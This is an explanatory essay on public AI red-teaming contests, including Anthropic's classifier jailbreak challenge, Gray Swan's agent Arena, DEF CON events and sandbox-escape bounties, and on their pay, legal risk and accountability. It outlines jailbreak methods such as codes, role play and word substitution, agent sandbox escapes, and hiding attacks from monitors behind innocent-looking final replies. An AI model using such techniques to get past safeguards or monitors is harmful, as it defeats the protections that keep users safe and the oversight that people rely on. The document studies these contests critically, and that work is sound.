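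Vercel offered $1 million in a two-week public challenge to break out of its sandbox, including up to $50,000 for a flaw that would let an attacker read or change another customer's data. Before the challenge, its chief technology officer had tried to break out using an AI model that anyone can download. The model failed, but it mapped the inner operating system and wrote a program to search for flaws. Contest organisers might reasonably prefer a sandbox that has survived such a challenge, though its survival would only show that those people and models hadn't found a way out in two weeks.

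### Monitoring and removal

Gray Swan attacks its simulated environments before using them, and has outside testers do the same, to see whether anything can escape. It also monitors the agents during a contest. Fredrikson gave Kahn the example of an agent that breaks out using a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Advance testing can close the escape routes that testers think of, and monitoring may reveal others. But monitoring prevents harm only if someone can disconnect the agent before it reaches a real target.

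Arena rules also require a human participant to drive each agent. If Gray Swan catches someone ignoring a misbehaving agent, it bars them from that contest and future ones. In 2025, it had banned bots and scripts altogether, citing fairness. The newer rule makes a particular person responsible for intervening, so players can't excuse themselves by saying the agent acted alone.

That person may not notice the problem, though. Dziemian and colleagues say the records of an agent's tool use are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Reading only the agent's final reply wouldn't help either, because players in their contest had to make that reply look innocent. The threat of a ban may make players more careful, but the ban comes after the misbehaviour. It is also unlikely to deter someone who never wanted the prize money, and such a person could try to return under another name.

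### Anthropic's public test

Simulated tools can't make dangerous information safe, because accurate instructions for a weapon are just as useful outside a contest. Anthropic faced this problem when it tested its constitutional classifiers, filters that check both users' requests and the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content.

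Anthropic first tested a prototype through an invitation-only bounty programme. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on all ten, but nobody found one. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version and invited the public to attack it from 3 to 10 February 2025.

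The public test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and eight questions about chemical weapons, which players had to pass in order. The first, which Willison (2025) published on his blog, asked about safety precautions for handling a nerve agent. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Its chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the participant count may leave out those who failed it.

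Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days of Anthropic's contest, but four entrants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that was a borderline case. The other two got all the answers without meeting Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. It had announced prizes only on 5 February, so the system withstood about three days of attempts by people who knew they could win money.

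Willison had criticised the earlier bounty for counting only universal jailbreaks, because a method that worked on some of the questions would still have shown a serious gap. Such a method could also be enough for misuse, since someone may need only one dangerous answer rather than eight. In the public test, Anthropic also reported and rewarded successes that weren't universal.

Limiting the test to one week and eight questions restricted what players could obtain, but the automatic grader may have helped them too much. It compared each answer with one from an internal model without safeguards, then reported whether the answer contained enough of the same detail. Anthropic acknowledges that this feedback made jailbreaks easier to find, because a real misuser would have to try the instructions to know whether they worked. A pass showed the player that an unguarded model had given similar details,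 though not that the answer was correct.

Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the test so that players could study them. It says that in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and repair weaknesses quickly. Keeping the classifiers fixed made the measurement clearer, but a successful jailbreak remained usable until the test ended.

HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says that players' discoveries showed Anthropic which parts of its defences to re-examine. HackerOne helped run the challenge and sells such services, but the claim is plausible because players found a universal jailbreak that nobody had found in the bounty programme.

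Anthropic has since offered more restricted tests. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes one that offered participants early access to updated classifiers and up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000. Applicants must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement before they see the questions, which are about biological threats. This makes it harder for strangers to collect dangerous answers.

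### Would harmless questions measure the same thing?

Some contests avoid dangerous information by giving players a harmless target. HackAPrompt had players make a model say a fixed phrase, and LMSYS (2024) ran a game in which they tried to make it say forbidden words. Like password games, these contests show little about whether a model protects dangerous knowledge. LMSYS regards an easily persuaded model as more controllable, which may be good or bad depending on how the model is used.

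A better stand-in would copy the whole defence but use it to protect harmless information. Anthropic illustrates its method with a list that allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. For a public contest, it could train a separate set of classifiers to forbid mustard recipes and let players try to obtain one. The methods that worked best in February 2025 included codes, role play and replacing suspicious words with innocent ones. None of these depends on chemistry, so players could try them on mustard recipes too.

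The classifiers also provided most of the protection in Anthropic's automated tests. Of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers on. A contest that used similar classifiers to block a harmless subject could therefore measure much of what the public test did.

A contest that substitutes a harmless subject, such as mustard recipes, for chemical weapons would miss weaknesses specific to the real subject. Chemical weapons share terms and methods with legitimate chemistry, so a filter has to distinguish a dangerous request from a question about pesticides. A filter for mustard recipes doesn't have quite the same problem. A jailbreak might also get detailed cooking advice but produce a confused answer about a difficult chemical process, especially if the player had disguised half the words.

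Anthropic could hold the public stage on a harmless subject, then give the winning methods to a few vetted testers to try on the real questions. If methods that beat the classifiers for one subject usually beat those for the other, later contests could rely more on the harmless version. If they didn't, developers would know that harmless contests were giving them false reassurance.

### Disturbing material and young players

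Players who succeed at some contest tasks may have to read or look at things that upset them. This is unlikely when the task is to steal a made-up password, but in March 2025 Gray Swan announced a public contest in which players used images to attack models, with tasks that included weapons and violations of privacy. Gray Swan's mid-2025 terms contain nothing about disturbing material or support for players who encounter it, and they exclude the company's liability for any damages arising from the contest.

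Prizes can encourage players to continue anyway. The spring 2025 agent contest set aside $45,000 to divide among successful attacks, so players could earn more by finding more of them. In Anthropic's test, the average participant spent about 11 hours on chemical weapons questions in a week. Organisers could describe the material before each challenge and let players skip the challenge without losing their place in the contest. Automatic grading protects staff from reading everything, but it doesn't protect the player who produced the text.

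Secrecy agreements may make it harder for distressed testers to seek help. The agreement for OpenAI's biology bounties covers even the model's replies, so a tester distressed by an answer might reasonably wonder whether she can discuss it with a doctor. An organiser could remove that doubt by adding a sentence to the agreement that permits such conversations.

Excluding minors from a contest doesn't stop them from trying the same attacks on an ordinary chatbot. One alternative is Heverin's school class, where students tested models with a teacher present. Even there, students asked models for a keylogger. A school could instead have students try to extract made-up secrets, so they could practise without asking for anything harmful.

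### Legal risk and safe harbours

A contest gives players permission to attack a particular system. A player who tries the same attack on a company's live chatbot may break its terms of service and lose their account, or face legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that rules AI companies wrote to prevent misuse also discourage well-meaning researchers from testing the companies' products.

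Longpre and colleagues propose that developers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish testers who follow stated rules. The promise would have both a legal and a technical part, so that researchers needn't fear a lawsuit or the suspension of their accounts. In return, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, researchers would protect people's privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the company's business. The protection would apply even if the research exposed the company to criticism.

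Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, writes that companies often change their models after release. A contest held before release therefore can't replace tests of the live product. But a safe harbour from one company can't bind other companies or public prosecutors, and a tester may still disagree with the company about whether she followed the rules.

The protection companies offer in 2026 is narrower than the proposal's. In *Security*, Gray Swan promises not to take legal action against people who report flaws in its own products in good faith and follow its policy. The policy excludes third-party services, so it wouldn't protect a player who tried an attack from the Arena on a bank's chatbot.

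OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts reports of attacks that reliably hijack a victim's agent, even if they don't count as ordinary security flaws. According to *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty*, a guide by the consultancy Generation Digital, jailbreaks are out of scope, especially if they cause no demonstrable harm. A hobbyist who jailbreaks ChatGPT out of curiosity probably shouldn't assume that the programme protects them.

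Only testers whom Anthropic accepts get free access to a separate version of its latest model, which has the same classifiers as the live one and is reserved for authorised testing. This is a practical way to reduce their risk of suspension, because the company expects attacks there. But the non-disclosure agreement creates a legal risk, because it forbids testers to reveal even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed, unless the company consents. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, would protect research that a company might prefer to keep quiet.

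Contest organisers could get written permission from each sponsor for players to repeat their successful attacks on its live product until a fixed date. The permission would require players to use named accounts and their own test data. Players could then find out whether an attack worked outside the contest without risking their accounts or a stranger's private information.

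## Who takes part, who pays and who gains?

Companies learn something from a contest whether or not players' attacks on their models succeed. A successful attack shows them a weakness, and a failed one is some evidence that a defence held. Players are less certain to gain, since most of them win nothing.

### The 2023 contest at DEF CON

DEF CON hosted a contest in August 2023 in which 2,244 people tested language models over two and a half days. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models, and Scale AI built the platform, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. AI Village ran the contest with two non-profits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI. The White House supported it, and *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) presented it as part of the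 Biden administration's work to protect Americans from harm and discrimination by AI.

*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* (2023) reports that each session lasted 50 minutes and offered 21 tasks, which left less than two and a half minutes per task for a player who tried them all. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* lists categories including political misinformation, demographic bias and claims by a chatbot to be sentient. Most of the tasks had little to do with stealing secrets. One model discriminated against a job candidate because of caste, and another referred to a 28th amendment to the US Constitution, which has only 27. Seven judges scored the submissions, and the winners got a graphics card.

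If everyone had played one session, the contest would have produced about 1,870 hours of testing, roughly what one full-time employee works in a year. Any of the companies could easily have paid for that much testing. The contest's advantage was the range of people it brought in, including students from community colleges (local two-year colleges in the US).

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants in such events, including some of these students. One student asked a model about her small home town in India and got a vague, general answer. This took no skill at breaking guardrails, but a developer's own staff would probably never have thought to ask about that town. Another student, quoted as Zuri, valued the chance to make AI development fairer, but worried that the companies appeared to be listening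 to communities while "they're just harvesting data".

### What came of it

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the main findings of the organisers' report, written by Victor Storchan and colleagues. The most successful methods, such as asking a model to play a role or write a story, were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. Players could also get a model to agree with something false by sounding like an authority on the subject. The report concludes that innocent users may do the same by accident, because people tell a chatbot about themselves and their opinions in a way they wouldn't with a search engine. When players were aggressive, the models' replies mostly matched the harmfulness of the players' messages without escalating, and a few calmed things down.

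These findings are useful, particularly the one about innocent users, which a contest about stealing passwords could not have produced. But they describe language models in general. The data did not show which company's model wrote each reply, and the models weren't comparable, because some were research versions with little safety training and others had extra layers of protection. An outsider therefore couldn't use the data to find out which company had the worst problem, or to check whether its next model was any better.

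Two of the companies that supplied models, Cohere and Google, also employed some of the report's authors, and the companies could review the report before publication. The authors say they carried out the analysis independently. The data did not include company names, which would have left the authors little opportunity to favour an employer but also spared all eight companies embarrassment.

There is little evidence of what the developers did with the results. NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers* said that the company was taking part partly to learn from the DEF CON community. The report suggests that developers could use the conversations to measure, for example, how often a model refuses, but its main findings don't mention any changes that developers made. Other uses are easier to trace. Crouse (2023), in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*,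 reports that the organisers shared the data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. Humane Intelligence used the data in 2024 to set up a bounty programme on bias.

### Who plays now

The best-known contests since then have mostly taken place online, for money. Gray Swan's Matt Fredrikson told Kahn that the community around the company's Arena had grown to about 15,000 people, measured by participation in its Discord channel. The company's figure is generous, since joining a chat channel takes a few seconds. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had 464 participants, about 3% of that number.

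Fredrikson says the 15,000 haven't left, but would have without a lot of work by Gray Swan. Fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models, he says, because the targets have changed from chatbots to agents. When the Arena opened in September 2024, clever players could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical knowledge. Fredrikson, whose business depends on a supply of new players, still thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

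Sander Schulhoff, the founder of Learn Prompting, helped at DEF CON in 2024 and writes in Learn Prompting's *What to Expect at Your First AI Red-Teaming Event* (2024) that most people at such conference events are complete beginners. Some had tested conventional computer systems but found that their skills didn't carry over directly. A weekend event can therefore introduce many people to attacking AI, whereas a prize contest against agents depends much more on people who are already good at it.

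### A few people do much of the work

Dziemian and colleagues warn that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. For example, four people, less than 1% of the participants, each supplied one of the four families of attacks that worked most widely.

That example is weaker evidence of concentration than the researchers' general observation that a few people contributed much more than everyone else. Each family consists of near-identical texts, which are likely to come from one person reusing a successful attack. The four families also contained only 98 attacks in total, a small share of those that succeeded.

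A similar pattern appeared at DEF CON. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that Cody Ho, who studied computer science at Stanford, had two of the four winning scores in 2023 after entering five times. He was presumably talented, and he also had up to five times as long to practise as someone who entered once. The following year, one security engineer won almost a third of the money the organisers paid out.

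The other players may still have learned something. But organisers can't use the quality of the best attacks as evidence that a contest trains large numbers of people, because those attacks may be almost no guide to what the typical player can do. Participants in the Arena made an average of 585 attempts each, but if a few people made thousands, the typical player made far fewer than 585.

Organisers could use the records they already have to publish how many attempts the median player made, how many players ever succeeded, and how many returned for a later contest and did better than newcomers against the same targets. If only a few hundred of the 15,000 players turned out to play regularly, the Arena could still be very good at finding weaknesses, but it would be training only hundreds of people.

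### What players earn

Prize money has grown quickly. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection are sponsoring the $300,000 in prizes for IPI Black, Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest. That is seven and a half times the prize pool of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena a year earlier. The table shows prize money per participant for five earlier contests.

| Contest | Prize money | Participants | Average per participant |
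|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | $37,500 | Over 2,800 | About $13 |
| DEF CON, 2024 | $7,400 | 495 | $15 |
| Anthropic's public test, February 2025 | $55,000 | 339 | $162 |
| Agent Red Teaming challenge, spring 2025 | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 | About $86 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, late 2025 | $40,000 | 464 | $86 |

Most players earn much less than the average. In Anthropic's test, four people shared the $55,000 in prize money and the other 335 got nothing. Participants spent 3,700 hours in total, so the prizes averaged about $15 an hour, which is low pay for specialised security work in the United States.

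Sponsors pay little for each successful attack. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successful attacks in the Agent Red Teaming challenge, so the prizes came to less than $3 for each. The full cost of each distinct attack is higher, because building the scenarios and running the platform also cost money, and many of the attacks were probably variations on one another. Sponsors also get the failed attempts for free, because they pay prizes only for success, and a developer can cite those failures as evidence that its model is secure.

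A contest that helps a company is harder to defend when players treat it as work and spend weeks on it in the hope of a prize than when they play for an evening's entertainment. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, a 2024 paper on the people who do this testing, places volunteers in a wider labour market. It describes companies shifting the work from their own staff, who usually have secure jobs, to outside suppliers that are often overseas. It also warns that asking people from marginalised groups to describe their own mistreatment so that a company can test its model can easily become exploitative.

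Low pay can also make the results worse. Singh and colleagues describe how workers whom Anthropic paid by the task took shortcuts, such as writing one template for an insulting question and swapping in different groups of people. Players at DEF CON in 2024 took similar shortcuts when offered $50 for single jailbreaks. A contest that pays a large prize for one difficult result avoids this problem but leaves nearly everyone unpaid. Organisers could reduce both problems by paying a modest fixed sum to anyone who submits a properly documented attempt, even a failed one, and keeping the large prizes for the best work.

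### Sponsors who are also targets

The companies that pay for a contest are often the ones whose models the players attack. They have a legitimate interest in finding their models' weaknesses, but they also want those models to look safe. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that governments and charitable foundations should fund some of this testing, so that testers don't depend on the developers for their income.

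The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena shows how close the two sides can be. Anthropic proposed the contest and advised on its design, and its Claude Opus 4.5 proved the hardest model to attack. Meta helped develop the scenarios. The resulting paper has 31 authors, of whom 17 worked for Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic and another five for the British and American government institutes.

The sponsors probably didn't rig the ranking. The site gave each model a random false name that differed from player to player, so nobody could go easy on Claude. Amazon also helped to design the scenarios, yet its Nova models were among the more vulnerable. It is harder to rule out a subtler bias. If a sponsor suggests scenarios like those it already uses in training, its model may do well on them without being safer elsewhere. Organisers could address this by having people with no model in the contest write some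 of the scenarios and reporting whether the ranking was the same on those.

A government authority runs Singapore's contest, so it does not depend on a developer to exist. Public funding has drawbacks too, since an official body may prefer tasks that suit its policies. The White House was a sponsor of the 2023 contest at DEF CON, and the organisers say they designed it to put the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights into practice. The Blueprint was a reasonable basis for choosing tasks, but it reflected a sponsor's priorities.

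### Turning attacks into products

A security company that runs a contest can earn money from it long after the prizes are paid out. Lakera's filter and Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, both rely partly on players' attacks, and Gandalf's players were not paid for theirs.

Lakera can fairly reply that players got a well-made free game and that the filter protects people who have never heard of it. A single attack is also worth very little until someone has collected and sorted millions of them. But players may not realise that their attacks are also used to build a product, and a sentence on the first screen would tell them. Companies could also release older attacks to researchers in return, once those attacks are harmless, though a company that sells protection has a commercial reason to wait longer than safety requires.

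In contests that charge for attempts, the players fund their own prizes. Freysa, a game in which an AI agent guarded a cryptocurrency wallet, charged for each message. Stormrae's King Arthur, the wallet game that about one player in 3,000 won, works similarly. According to the company's figures, winners received $28,000, and 70% of players' spending goes into the prize pool. If the $28,000 was the whole pool and came entirely from that share, players had spent about $40,000 in total, or roughly 60 cents a prompt.

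These are small sums for most people, and the fun may well have been worth the money. But the fees create an awkward incentive for a security test. An organiser that takes a share of every fee earns most when players often come close to breaking the target but rarely succeed, and it gains nothing by explaining to losing players why their attacks failed. A beginner who wants to learn would do better with Gandalf, which is free.

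### Security theatre

Critics also question whether these events make AI any safer. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues (2024) apply the term "security theatre" to claims about red teaming. The term refers to measures that make people feel protected without doing much to protect them. Their case studies include the 2023 DEF CON contest. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but they object to treating it as the answer to every risk when people disagree about what it involves and what a company should do afterwards.

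Singh and colleagues interviewed several practitioners who had experienced this problem themselves. One security specialist called the exercises a bit of a waste of time because developers had no process for acting on what testers found. Another tester, a contractor on one exercise, never learned whether the company had changed its filters or its content policy because of his work. They were mostly describing private exercises, so their experience doesn't show that companies ignored the players at DEF CON. But a contractor can at least ask the company what happened, while a student who spent 50 minutes at a laptop in Las Vegas can hardly do so.

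A practitioner quoted as Paras compares red teaming to a rapid test for COVID-19. A positive result probably means there is a problem, but a negative one doesn't mean there isn't. A company therefore learns something true when players break its model. But if they fail and the company advertises the model as safe, it turns a sound contest into theatre, because that claim goes far beyond what a few weeks of attacks could show.

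The two DEF CON contests suggest that more publicity doesn't necessarily bring more accountability. CSET describes the 2023 event as the product of a high-profile partnership with the White House, and the 2024 event as "less flashy and more procedural". The 2024 contest had only 495 participants, compared with 2,244 in 2023. However, everyone knew whose model they were testing and could check the developers' published claims, and the developers amended the model card after one of the winning reports. The available evidence doesn't show a similar correction from the 2023 contest.

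Contests would be much harder to dismiss as just for show if organisers got each developer to agree beforehand to publish, within about six months, what it did about the main findings. A developer could choose not to fix a problem as long as it explained why. A company that refused these terms would be asking the public for free testing while keeping the right to ignore the results.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

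Whoever chooses the tasks largely determines what a contest can find. The 21 categories at DEF CON made players less likely to all crowd into the same few problems. But Paras points out that people with a list tend to rely on it, even when the organisers encourage them to look further. Others told Singh and colleagues that open instructions reveal harms no one had thought of and let testers apply their own values instead of the developer's.

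An organiser could easily combine the two approaches by using a list for most of a contest and leaving the last part open. Singh and colleagues object more fundamentally that the public gets to test systems only after companies have built them. They compare this to reporting an offensive post on social media, where a complaint becomes a tick in one of the company's boxes. A player can show that a chatbot discriminates by caste, but nobody asks her whether an employer should use a chatbot to choose staff.

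This argument fairly describes what contests can't do, but it is a weaker reason not to hold them, because people who have watched a model fail are better able to argue about where it should be used. SeedAI and a local group, Black Tech Street, tried to connect the two at an event in the Greenwood District of Tulsa, Oklahoma, where participants also tried out uses that mattered to them, such as planning a new business. One participant asked a model about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black community in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir, and it couldn't answer. Another thought most participants were near beginner level and the event gave them too much at once.

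### What access is worth

Defenders of public contests point out that without them, a developer would usually decide what to test, choose the testers and report the results itself. Storchan and colleagues argue that this leaves the people who will live with the technology out of its design and evaluation. Even an imperfect contest lets people who don't work for the developer test its model, and the 2023 event let them test commercial models that the public could not otherwise have tested together.

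Contests can also lead to work. Gray Swan's relaunched Arena offers training certificates and beginner challenges that stay open between competitions, and the company invites the best players to help test real systems. A student at the 2023 contest said many of her fellow students planned to go back to college and work on generative AI. They may not have followed through on plans made at the end of an exciting weekend, but the example of the lawyer from Melbourne suggests that talent can turn up in people a security firm would never have thought to interview.

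This route may be open to fewer people than it appears. A player who wants an invitation has to stand out among people who make hundreds or thousands of attempts, usually without pay. A student with a part-time job has less time to do this than a well-paid engineer with free evenings. The community-college students at DEF CON brought experience that the companies lacked, but the Arena rewards people for beating models, and experience such as knowing a small town in India doesn't help with that. If organisers want to keep such people, they will probably have to pay for their time.
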